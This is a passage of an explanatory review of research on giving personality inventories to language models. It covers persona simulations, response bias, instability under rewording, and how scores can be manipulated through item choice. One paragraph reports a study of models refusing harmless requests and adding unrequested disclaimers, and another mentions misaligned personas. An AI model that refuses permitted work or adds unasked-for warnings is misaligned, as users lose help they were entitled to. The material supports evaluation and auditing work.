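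The researchers were reassured by the correlations between the ordinary trait scores and scores derived from the factors, which averaged between 0.62 and 0.73 in four leading models. But some individual correlations were very low. The correlation for extraversion was 0.41 in GPT-4o and 0.19 in Llama 2-Chat 70B, so in those models the ordinary extraversion score and the factor named extraversion measured quite different things.

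### What differences between personas can show

Because the respondents are personas, the statistics provide little evidence of how a model behaves without a persona. Suppose one model is polite by default and another is rude, but both play the 50 personas identically. They would get the same alphas, convergent correlations and gaps, although an auditor would want to tell the two models apart.

In the study, Flan-PaLM's median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 as the model grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. On the IPIP-NEO, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably. Whether the larger models appear more agreeable therefore depends on the inventory, even though scores on the two correlate well across personas. A regulator who required an agreeableness score of at least 3.5 on the BFI would fail the smallest model and pass the other two.

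The 1,250 simulated respondents are also not fully independent, because they come from 50 biographies, each used 25 times with different wording. A correlation of 0.59 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.63 with 1,250 independent respondents, but about 0.37 to 0.75 with 50. The true uncertainty depends on how much the wording changes the answers, but the biographies alone can't justify the narrower interval. The difference between 0.90 for GPT-4o and zero for the base models is too large for this to explain, but small differences between models are hard to interpret.

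Common method bias affects the 11 external criteria because the model also answered those questionnaires while playing the same characters. When it describes a kind character as unlikely to get into fights, this is evidence that it has learned how kindness relates to fighting.

Serapio-García and colleagues partly share this view. They found that the models with better validity also did better on published tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, and they suggest that the same abilities help a model emulate a personality. If so, the validity statistics may partly measure how capable a model is, and a highly capable model with an unpleasant default manner could have excellent statistics while a gentle but less capable model fails.

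### Shaping traits with adjectives

The researchers also tested whether they could set a model's scores deliberately. They started with 70 pairs of opposite adjectives from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, such as "silent" and "talkative", and expanded the list to 104 trait adjectives by their count. They described nine levels of each trait by adding words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". For the highest level of extraversion, they told the model to answer as somebody who is extremely talkative, extremely energetic and so on, and then gave it one of the 50 biographies.

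One experiment varied a single trait at a time. Five traits at nine levels gave 45 profiles, and pairing each profile with 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts. Each of the 12 instruction-tuned models answered the whole IPIP-NEO for every prompt. For 11 of them, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, almost the full range of the scale. Mistral 7B Instruct's rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

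Setting all five traits at once, each to extremely low or extremely high, was harder. In GPT-4o, the average distance between the low and high medians fell from about 3.5 points to about 2.5. For agreeableness, the range shrank from 1.07–4.66 to 1.88–4.32. The score for one trait therefore depended partly on the rest of the character description in the prompt.

The experiments show that the scores respond to changes in the trait described in the prompt, as a working test's scores should. But the prompts and the test items overlap heavily in meaning. A model told that it is extremely talkative can agree that it talks to many people at parties without having a personality of its own. A person who read the same prompt could also fill in the questionnaire as instructed without becoming more talkative.

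The size of the changes matters more to an auditor than their accuracy. The same model weights produced agreeableness scores near the bottom or the top of the scale, depending on a few lines of text. Any report of a score therefore needs to include the prompt that produced it.

### Personality in social media posts

For the comparison with social media posts, Serapio-García and colleagues used four models: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. They reused the 2,250 prompts from the single-trait experiment but replaced the questionnaire item with an instruction to write Facebook updates in character on topics such as work, family and romantic life. They aimed for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the other three models.

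The researchers scored the models' posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that predicts personality from writing. Its developers trained it on real social media updates that were never public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. The questionnaire and post scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire robustly predicted personality in the models' behaviour.

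The posts are better evidence than another questionnaire because the models had to write their own text. However, the adjectives in the prompt influenced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, which may be enough to explain the correlation. If a prompt says a character is extremely unkind, the model will give unkind answers and write unkind posts, and the two will agree even if neither reveals anything about the model itself.

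A rough calculation suggests that the prompt alone could explain the reported average correlation of 0.67 between the questionnaire and the posts. Across the four models, the requested level had an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with the questionnaire score and 0.68 to 0.82 with the score for the posts. If the questionnaire and the posts had nothing in common except the requested level, their correlation in each model would be about the product of that model's two numbers. These products range from 0.65 to 0.79, so the reported 0.67 is within the range. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used a different type of correlation and a different selection of prompts for the 0.67.

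A stricter test would be whether, among characters with the same requested level of agreeableness, those with higher questionnaire scores also write more agreeable posts. The preprint doesn't report such a test. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people write on Facebook without being told how extraverted to be. The prompts also spread the characters evenly between the extremes of a trait, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle, and this wider spread raises correlations.

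In one of the study's examples, the prompt for extremely low openness described the character as "extremely socially conservative", and Flan-PaLM 540B wrote posts with conservative political views. The researchers suggest that examples like this may reflect biases in the training data, but this one also shows how directly the posts can follow the prompt.

Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their writing task used single requests rather than conversations over many turns, and they call for more varied tasks that test particular traits. They used only English questionnaires and models trained mostly on text from Western Europe and North America. They also suggest that tests written for language models might measure the models' traits more accurately.

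The study doesn't directly test the preprint's claim that the method can predict toxic behaviour across a broad range of tasks. The researchers measured personality in posts that the models wrote in assigned roles, not how often a model with no assigned personality insults or threatens users. Two of the study's co-authors, Stephen Fitz and Peter Romero, later worked with colleagues to examine how personality prompts affect models' performance on tests of capability and safety. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), they wrote that little was known about how changing a model's personality traits affects its behaviour.

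The procedure may be more useful to auditors than these scores. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the procedure as a framework for validating "a given AI evaluation" and testing how well it predicts real behaviour. An auditor could apply the same standards to a different questionnaire, using whole products instead of personas as respondents and a count of harmful replies as the criterion.

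### Models exaggerate the correlations found in people

The swimmer in the example is fictional, so nobody can check whether the swimmer is as cooperative as a model's answers imply. Later researchers gave models the questionnaire answers of real people, to compare each simulated respondent with the person it was based on.

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used data from 816 people in China. They gave each model a person's answers to 20 Big Five items and asked it to predict that person's answers on nine other scales, covering subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They compared the correlations between scales in the models' predictions with those in the human data.

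The models reproduced the pattern of correlations very well, and better than a method based only on similarity of meaning between items, but they made the correlations too strong. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the models' correlations to the human ones, where a slope of 1 would mean that they are equally strong overall. The slope was above 1 for every language model they tested, including GPT-5, and was 1.42 for Google's Gemini 2.5. If Gemini's line passed through zero, two traits that correlate at 0.40 in people would correlate at about 0.57 in its answers.

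Hsu, Chou and Chen extended this approach in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on empathy, emotion, peace of mind, the Big Five, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model answer the other six as that student, one item at a time. They repeated this with each questionnaire as the starting point and with 14 versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

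The smallest models weakened the human correlations, with slopes as low as 0.52, while the larger instruction-tuned ones exaggerated them, with slopes up to 1.53. For example, if a student reports being anxious, a larger model may also portray the student as lonely and dissatisfied with life, although many anxious students are neither.

Liu and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation. People answer questionnaires with some random error, which weakens the correlations between scales, and a model may simply leave that error out. Psychologists can estimate what a correlation would be without it:

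r_corrected = r_observed / √(α_x × α_y)

Here α_x and α_y are the reliabilities of the two scales. If both are 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.50 after correction. A model that produced a correlation of 0.50 would then have removed the noise without exaggerating the relationship between the scales.

Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations in this way and found that their models with at least 7 billion parameters still exaggerated them, with slopes of 1.19 to 1.39. They got this result when they treated each of the seven questionnaires as one scale. When they divided the questionnaires into 16 subscales, the corrected slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, so the exaggeration disappeared.

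Hsu and colleagues blame some very short subscales. Their Big Five questionnaire has only two items per trait, which makes alpha unstable and often very low, and dividing by a low alpha inflates the human correlation. When they kept only subscales with an alpha of at least 0.80, the slopes rose again to between 1.22 and 1.36, but this left just five subscales and ten pairs. With a cut-off of 0.70, which kept nine subscales, the average slope was 0.94. The models clearly make the correlations stronger than in people's actual answers, but it is uncertain whether they exaggerate the underlying relations between traits.

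Either way, the finding complicates the criterion standard in the 18-model study, under which a correlation stronger than the human one counts as a pass. A model that exaggerates the correlations between traits would meet that standard more easily than one that matches the human correlations exactly. An auditor who wants an accurate simulation of people would need an upper limit on the correlations as well as a lower one.

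The studies also differ on base models. In the 18-model study, base models produced correlations near zero. Hsu and colleagues found slopes of 1.00 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 1.28 for that of Qwen 2.5 14B. They used newer models, and their prompt contained a person's actual answers instead of a few remarks about hobbies. Some base models can therefore produce coherent personality answers when given enough information, and the earlier failures may be partly due to the prompts and the age of the models.

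Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. For each of the 16 subscales, they took the difference between the activations for a person with very high answers and those for a person with very low answers. This difference gives a direction in the space of possible activations. They checked whether traits that are correlated in people have similar directions in the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, the similarities between directions correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations between traits. In all seven base models the correlation was 0.14 or less, even though some of them gave answers with a human-like pattern.

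Evidence of this kind could help to show how a model arrives at its answers, which Lin asks for in claims about a model's traits, but it is incomplete so far. Hsu and colleagues added such directions to a model's activations while it answered. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, adding directions calculated one way changed the answers in a pattern that weakly matched the human correlations (0.28), while directions calculated another way gave no statistically significant match. They conclude that the activations contain information about traits, but say they haven't shown that the models use these directions to produce their answers.

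## Comparisons across many models

A school choosing a chatbot wants to know how one model differs from another, and it can't learn that from statistics about the characters each model can play. To compare models, researchers give them all the same inventory with the same neutral prompt and count each model as one respondent.

Many of these comparisons cover only a few models. Mainz University's covered seven. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six models the BFI-2, a 60-item update of the BFI. They found significant differences on four of the five traits, grouped models with similar profiles, and suggested that such results could inform the selection and governance of AI systems.

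An auditor could use these results if models with different scores really differed in the trait. Six or seven models are too few to check this with the usual statistics, so the best evidence comes from researchers who tested many more models or compared models with very large samples of people.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B. They compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online. The group also presented its findings in a workshop paper, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*

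They calculated what they call agree bias. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then on a scale from 1 to 5

agree bias = F − (6 − R)

Agree bias is the score on items like "I am the life of the party" minus the score on opposite items like "I don't talk a lot", whose answers are reversed so that 5 becomes 1. A person who answers 4 to the first kind and 2 to the second has an agree bias of 4 − 4 = 0. A program that answers 5 to everything has an agree bias of 5 − 1 = 4. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of people but not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had about 1.5, which was significant. Sühr and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to agree during training, because human raters may prefer answers that agree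 with them.

The group also examined the factor structure of the BFI-2. This analysis requires varied answers, but without personas the GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at higher temperatures. The researchers therefore used 100 personas from the 18-model study. In another version, they used no personas but fixed the first answer and let the model continue from there.

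When people answer the BFI-2, the items form five blocks, one for each trait. Extraversion items, for example, correlate strongly with each other and only weakly with items for the other four traits. Within each block, reverse-keyed items correlate negatively with forward-keyed ones. None of the three models produced five clean blocks in any version of the experiment, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

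Sühr and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies which items belong to which trait and calculates how well the answers fit that grouping. Their measures of fit included the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common minimum. The table shows the CFI for the BFI-2 when each persona answered all the items in one conversation. The first two columns are averages over the five traits.

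| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three narrower factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 (on the 50-item test) |

People also fall short of 0.95 in every column, so a low figure for a model is weak evidence on its own. The middle column is more informative. Psychologists divide extraversion, for example, into sociability, assertiveness and energy level. This finer division describes people's answers much better than a single factor does, but it describes GPT-4's answers much worse. Earlier research reached an acceptable fit for people by adding a factor for the habit of agreeing. When Sühr and colleagues tried this with the models, the calculation never converged.

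Researchers normally test measurement invariance in steps. They first check that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups. Then they require equal factor loadings, then equal constants as well, and finally equal amounts of random error. Sühr and colleagues stopped at the first step because no model's answers fitted the human structure well enough to make the later comparisons worthwhile.

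The alphas did not reveal this. They averaged 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, values that Sühr and colleagues note could be mistaken for a sign of good reliability. But alpha assumes that the items measure one thing, and the factor analysis had contradicted that assumption. The experiment covered only three models from 2023, with 100 personas each, and the researchers accepted that other models or a longer inventory might do better.

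### Separating a trait from a response bias

In spring 2026 another group of researchers tested 56 instruction-tuned models without personas and treated each one as a single respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers used the 300-item IPIP-NEO, a personality inventory, and a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the personality inventory and 1,507 who had taken the risk tests.

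Their method assumes that an answer to an item has four ingredients:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b pushes every answer the same way whatever the item says, and ε is random error. Averaging over many items largely removes the error, which leaves

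F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait raises F and lowers R, while the bias raises both. Subtracting the second equation from the first therefore eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers to the extraversion items on a scale from 1 to 5 average 4.2 for the forward-keyed items and 3.8 for the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is close to the middle of the scale on extraversion and has a strong tendency to agree. A researcher would report an extraversion score of 4.2 using only the forward-keyed items, or 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 after recoding if they used only the reverse-keyed ones.

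The agree bias in the 2023 experiment is exactly twice b, so GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 corresponds to a b of 0.3, and GPT-3.5's 1.5 corresponds to a b of 0.75.

To find out what makes respondents differ from one another, the researchers looked at the correlation between F and R across respondents. If the trait and the bias are independent, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², the variance of the trait plus the variance of the bias. Their covariance is σ_b² − σ_θ², because the bias moves them together and the trait moves them apart. The correlation is therefore

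ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and rearranging it gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

The bias share ranges from zero, when respondents differ only in the trait (ρ = −1), to 100 per cent, when they differ only in bias (ρ = +1).

On the IPIP-NEO, the bias share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models, which corresponds to correlations of about −0.82 to −0.68 for people and +0.62 to +0.80 for models. People who agree more strongly that they are the life of the party tend to disagree more strongly that they don't talk a lot, whereas models that agree more strongly with one statement tend to agree more strongly with the other. Random error pulls both correlations towards zero and both shares towards 50 per cent, so the true gap between people and models is probably slightly larger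 than reported.

If 85 per cent of the differences between models come from bias, 15 per cent still come from something that responds to the content of the items, so the formula doesn't show that models lack traits. Researchers could try to measure that 15 per cent, but an ordinary score from a poorly balanced inventory would mostly reflect the bias.

### Reliability that comes from bias

The same variances show how a response bias inflates alpha. After the usual recoding, two items keyed in the same direction have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and two items keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². If the two variances sum to 1 and bias accounts for 0.85, as in a typical model comparison, these covariances are 1 and 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. If a test has only forward-keyed items, every pair therefore has a large positive covariance, but if it has equal numbers of forward-keyed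 and reverse-keyed items, the positive and negative covariances nearly cancel.

With a bias share of 0.12, the two covariances for people would be 1 and 0.76, so people's answers look fairly consistent on either kind of test.

The 56-model study shows this pattern across 29 instruments, counting each IPIP-NEO trait as one. The share of reverse-keyed items on an instrument correlated with the average correlation between its items at −0.95 among the models, compared with −0.41 among people. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items but fell to around zero or below on balanced ones, including −0.52 on one task.

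The battery included choices between gambles, where a respondent who always picks the option in the same position can produce the same kind of false consistency as on a questionnaire. If the riskier gamble is always option A, a habit of choosing A looks like a taste for risk. Replacing self-reports with choices therefore doesn't remove the problem unless the designer also balances the options, so that the riskier gamble is option A half the time and the habit's effect cancels out.

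Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models sometimes misread, and this might have explained the result. The researchers repeated the personality analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, and the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers changed by at most 0.08. They also varied how they collected the answers, whether the model could see earlier items, and the order of the options. The correlation of −0.95 never became weaker than −0.83.

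### Profiles that depend on the choice of items

When a test contains both kinds of item, the usual score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

where p is the share of reverse-keyed items. The model with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0 scores 4.2 when p is zero, 3.4 when p is 40 per cent, 3.2 when p is 50 per cent and 2.2 when every item is reverse-keyed. Each researcher could follow the standard scoring rules and still report a different personality.

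The order of two models can also change. Suppose a second model has a trait level of 3.6 and no bias, so it scores 3.6 on any selection of items.

| Items in the test | First model | Second model | Which looks more extraverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed only | 4.2 | 3.6 | First |
| Half of each | 3.2 | 3.6 | Second |
| Reverse-keyed only | 2.2 | 3.6 | Second |

A developer who wanted the first model to look more extraverted could choose a short inventory with mostly forward-keyed items. The researchers warn that people can manufacture a profile this way, and a developer who picked a short form for convenience might do so by accident. Outsiders can detect the problem by calculating F and R, but only if they can see the answers to each item as well as the trait score.

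The researchers calculated each model's profile twice, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.23 for the proprietary ones, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. More capable models generally had less bias, but even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles on the two sets of items. The bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51 on average) than on the personality instruments (0.30). The researchers suggest this may be because models saw more text about personality tests during training.

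The equivalent figure for people was 0.09, but this understates the bias of a typical individual. The researchers calculated it from the averages of the whole human sample, in which one person's habit of agreeing offsets another's habit of disagreeing. The bias shares allow a fairer comparison because the researchers calculated them from differences between individuals in both groups.

Reverse-keying half of the items removes the bias from the average score, because the bias term in the formula is zero when p is 50 per cent. The IPIP-NEO is already close to this, with 40 to 60 per cent of the items for each trait reverse-keyed, so a model with a bias of 1.0 would score at most 0.2 points too high or too low. The researchers also propose an easier fix, reversing the answer scale on half of the items, but nobody has tested it yet. Reversing the scale on all of the items didn't help.

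### Little variation across 244 models

Even with the bias removed, test scores may not usefully distinguish models. *Personality Without Persons?*, by Zierahn and colleagues, compared five Big Five inventories on content validity and gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores.

If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points overall, their variance would be 0.25. Three per cent of that is 0.0075, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 points between models. Most models would be within a tenth of a point of the average, so an auditor would be ranking them on very small differences.

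Zierahn and colleagues' 3 per cent is the share of all the variance in scores that lay between models. The 81 to 90 per cent in the 56-model study is a share of only the differences between models, which that study divided into trait and bias. Both results can be right if the models' average scores are close together and much of the remaining difference between them is bias.

Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85 per cent of their variance, so separate scores for the four traits would add little information to a single score. A shared response bias could produce this result on an inventory with mostly forward-keyed items, as could a tendency for some models to describe themselves more favourably than others on every trait.

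Differences between models may be easier to find with items about what models do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and reverse-keyed about half of them. The answers of 25 models formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data. However, Contreras kept only the 100 of 240 items that best fitted the factors, and keyed each in the direction in which it actually loaded. A shared habit of agreeing can survive that procedure, because it would make opposite items load in the same direction. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies also ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

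### Why simulated respondents give better results

The good results for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B in the 18-model study come from differences between personas, and the poor results for the 56 models come from differences between models. The same response equation can produce both results. The table first shows three personas played by one model, which differ in extraversion but share the model's tendency to agree. It then shows three models without personas, which have the same extraversion but differ in how readily they agree.

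| Respondent | Trait | Bias | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy persona | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average persona | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Outgoing persona | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model A | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Across the personas, F and R correlate at −1, so the bias share is zero and the test looks perfect. The correlation doesn't reveal the bias because the bias is the same for every persona. Across the models, F and R correlate at +1 and the bias share is 100 per cent. Model C could be the model that played the three personas.

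In real data, a model's bias can change with the persona or the wording of the prompt. But the example still shows why better validation with personas cannot settle the audit question. A prompt that calls one character "extremely talkative" and another "extremely silent" creates a large difference in the trait. Models trained to be similar kinds of assistant differ much less, so bias makes up a larger share of the measured differences between them.

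Models given personas can also produce more orderly data than real people do. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questionnaire items about work as those employees. The models usually got the direction of the relationships right, but they used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation within one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such over-coherent answers inflate consistency statistics.

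One study of 37 models combined six kinds of similarity to human data into one score from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that copied the distributions and correlations in other employees' answers, without using a language model, scored 0.82. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the factor structure of 10 models' answers matched the human one no better than chance.

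### Disagreement about social desirability

Zierahn and colleagues found that the scores of instruction-tuned models were shifted towards socially desirable traits compared with those of their base versions. They attribute this to alignment training, in which developers teach a model to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Serapio-García and colleagues found a similar result for personas, with the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B scoring higher than the base versions on the four desirable traits and lower on neuroticism.

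Some of that shift may occur because the base models could not follow the task. In the 18-model study, at least half of the base model PaLM 62B's scores on each BFI trait were identical, whatever the persona. If a base model ignores the content of the items and its tuned version responds to it, the scores will change even if training did not make the model describe itself more favorably.

The researchers who tested 56 models doubt that this kind of training explains the response bias. A model that had learned to please people should lean towards agreeing, but only some of the models did, and others leaned towards disagreeing. All three models in the 2023 experiment leaned towards agreeing, but three models are too few to show whether this is a general pattern.

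They also point out that the bias term in their equations does not capture social desirability. A model that presents itself as kind would agree that it cares about others and disagree that it insults people. Suppose its answers average 4.6 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 1.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The formulas give a trait level of 3 + 3.2/2 = 4.6 and a bias of 6.0/2 − 3 = 0, so the method counts all of the model's favorable self-description as agreeableness. Even with a perfectly balanced inventory, an auditor could not distinguish an agreeable model from one that has learned to describe itself as agreeable.

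The two findings can both be true. If training raised every model's agreeableness score by one point, the average would rise, say from 3.0 to 4.0, but the differences between models would stay the same. The bias share is calculated only from those differences, and all 56 models had been through such training, so it would not reflect a shift they shared. Zierahn and colleagues could detect the shift because they compared models from before and after the training.

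The researchers still disagree about what causes the profiles. Zierahn and colleagues think training plays a large role, and Contreras similarly suggests that training gives models a coherent way of describing themselves as helpful assistants. The 56-model researchers regard the response bias as a possibly separate phenomenon with an unknown cause. Calculating F and R for the base and tuned versions of the same models would help to decide between these views by showing whether training changes the trait level, the bias or both. The 56-model researchers also call for tests of base models.

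### Limits of the model comparisons

The 56-model study used temperature zero for every answer, so the software always took the most probable option. The researchers chose this setting for reproducibility and consider it unlikely that random sampling would change such large effects. Other results suggest that the setting has some influence. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found that extraversion and neuroticism scores changed with temperature. In Kriegmair and Wulff's study of word ratings, averages of sampled ratings matched human ratings better than temperature-zero ratings did for all ten models. The correlation improved by only 0.03, which supports the view that the effect is small.

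Each model also answered in one default state, so the study doesn't show how a system prompt would change the bias. The equation has no term for a preference for the middle or the extremes of the scale, and it assumes that the bias is unrelated to the trait.

A sample of 56 models limits the conclusions more than a sample of 56 people would, because the models aren't fully independent. The researchers counted different sizes of the same model, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as separate respondents. If all 56 were independent, a correlation of 0.70 between F and R would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.81, which gives a bias share between 77 and 91 per cent, far above the human figure.

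With only the ten proprietary models, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.13 to 0.92, and the bias share could be from 56 to 96 per cent. The researchers say this group is too small for the standard statistical tests. It also had the least bias when they tested it in April and May 2026. If the bias continues to fall as models become more capable, newer proprietary models may have less, and an auditor would need to measure it again for each one.

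## Experiments that change the wording or reveal the test

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the test. If a score describes the model, it should stay about the same when they shuffle the questions, replace "is talkative" with "has a lot to say", or ask twenty questions at once instead of one at a time.

*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) compared models' answers in a "Yes" or "No" format with their answers in a "True" or "False" format, and also reversed the meaning of each question. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, cite this and other early work as evidence that minor changes to a prompt or its format can change the answers substantially.

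### Question order, paraphrase and reasoning

For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers from 29 models. Their procedure, PERSIST, used the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, whose 27 items measure manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models had up to 671 billion parameters, but those from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic were used only in the experiments on reasoning.

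The researchers asked the questions one at a time, usually leaving the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and repeated each questionnaire in 250 random orders. In most experiments they set the temperature to zero, so that differences between runs came from the order, not random sampling. They also used a language model to help write 100 paraphrases of each item, assigned personas, and had some models write out their reasoning before answering. For each item they calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs.

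| Change | Effect on the variation in answers |
|---|---|
| Larger models | Less variation, but the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 even in models with over 400 billion parameters |
| Paraphrasing items instead of reordering them | More variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones |
| Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation | Much more variation in the 19 smaller models, less in the four larger ones |
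| Reasoning before answering | More variation |
| Personas | Less variation for a Buddhist monk, more for a person with schizophrenia |
| Items adapted for language models | No significant difference |

A model's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answers 4 in nine question orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth. The BFI has nine items for agreeableness. If reordering affects them independently, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1. If all nine move together, the standard deviation stays at 0.3. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested may typically differ by only about a tenth of a point, so question order alone could make two models change places in a ranking.

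The larger models also gave more extreme and more socially desirable answers, and some trait scores fell outside the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that this alone could reduce the variation, because a model that nearly always answers 5 has no room to vary upwards.

They wrote the adapted items to test whether the instability came from asking models about human experiences. For example, they changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The adaptation didn't help in either version of the paper. In the extended version, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025), answers to the adapted items were significantly less stable than answers to the originals. In the conference paper, the difference was no longer significant. The comparison is limited because nine of the 44 BFI items are identical in both questionnaires and nobody has validated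 the adapted ones. Items can evidently suit a model better, as Zierahn and colleagues' adapted items did, without making its answers more stable.

When the models reasoned before answering, they wrote different justifications in different runs and arrived at different answers. They also tended to give a higher probability to whichever answer they chose, possibly because the answer follows from the reasoning. Once a model has written that it enjoys long conversations, for example, "agree" is very likely to come next. An auditor therefore can't use the probability of one answer to judge whether the model would give it again.

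According to the paper's abstract, misaligned personas (those that conflict with how developers want a model to behave) gave significantly more variable answers. The detailed results in the extended version show this for the persona with schizophrenia but not for the antisocial one. This is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment.

Experiments by Tosato and colleagues support the claim that models' answers to questionnaires depend on order and wording, and that large models are less affected than small ones. Their conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour goes further than this evidence.

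### Separating the persona from the wording of the prompt

A spread of 0.3 or 0.5 points means little without a comparison. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a prompt's wording with the effect of the persona assigned to the model. They tested 13 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on the BFI and the Short Dark Triad.

They chose five personas and wrote or collected five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt: the persona description, the task instruction, the item, and the answer symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V). All the combinations together make 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the five answers.

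They compared the answers to two prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of the probability moved multiplied by how far it moves to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a model gives all its probability to "agree" with one prompt, and half to "agree" and half to "strongly agree" with another. Half of the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. Between prompts that differed only in wording and symbols, the average distance on the BFI ranged from 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model.

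The researchers then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained, and from this an artefact share:

artefact share = (variation explained by wording and symbols) / (variation explained by wording and symbols + variation explained by the persona)

If the persona explains 20 per cent of the variation in the answers to an item and the other four parts explain 12, 10, 5 and 3 per cent, the artefact share is 30/50, or 60 per cent. For most models and most items, the share was above 50 per cent. The share was lower in larger models, but at 14 billion parameters it was still above 50 per cent for some items.

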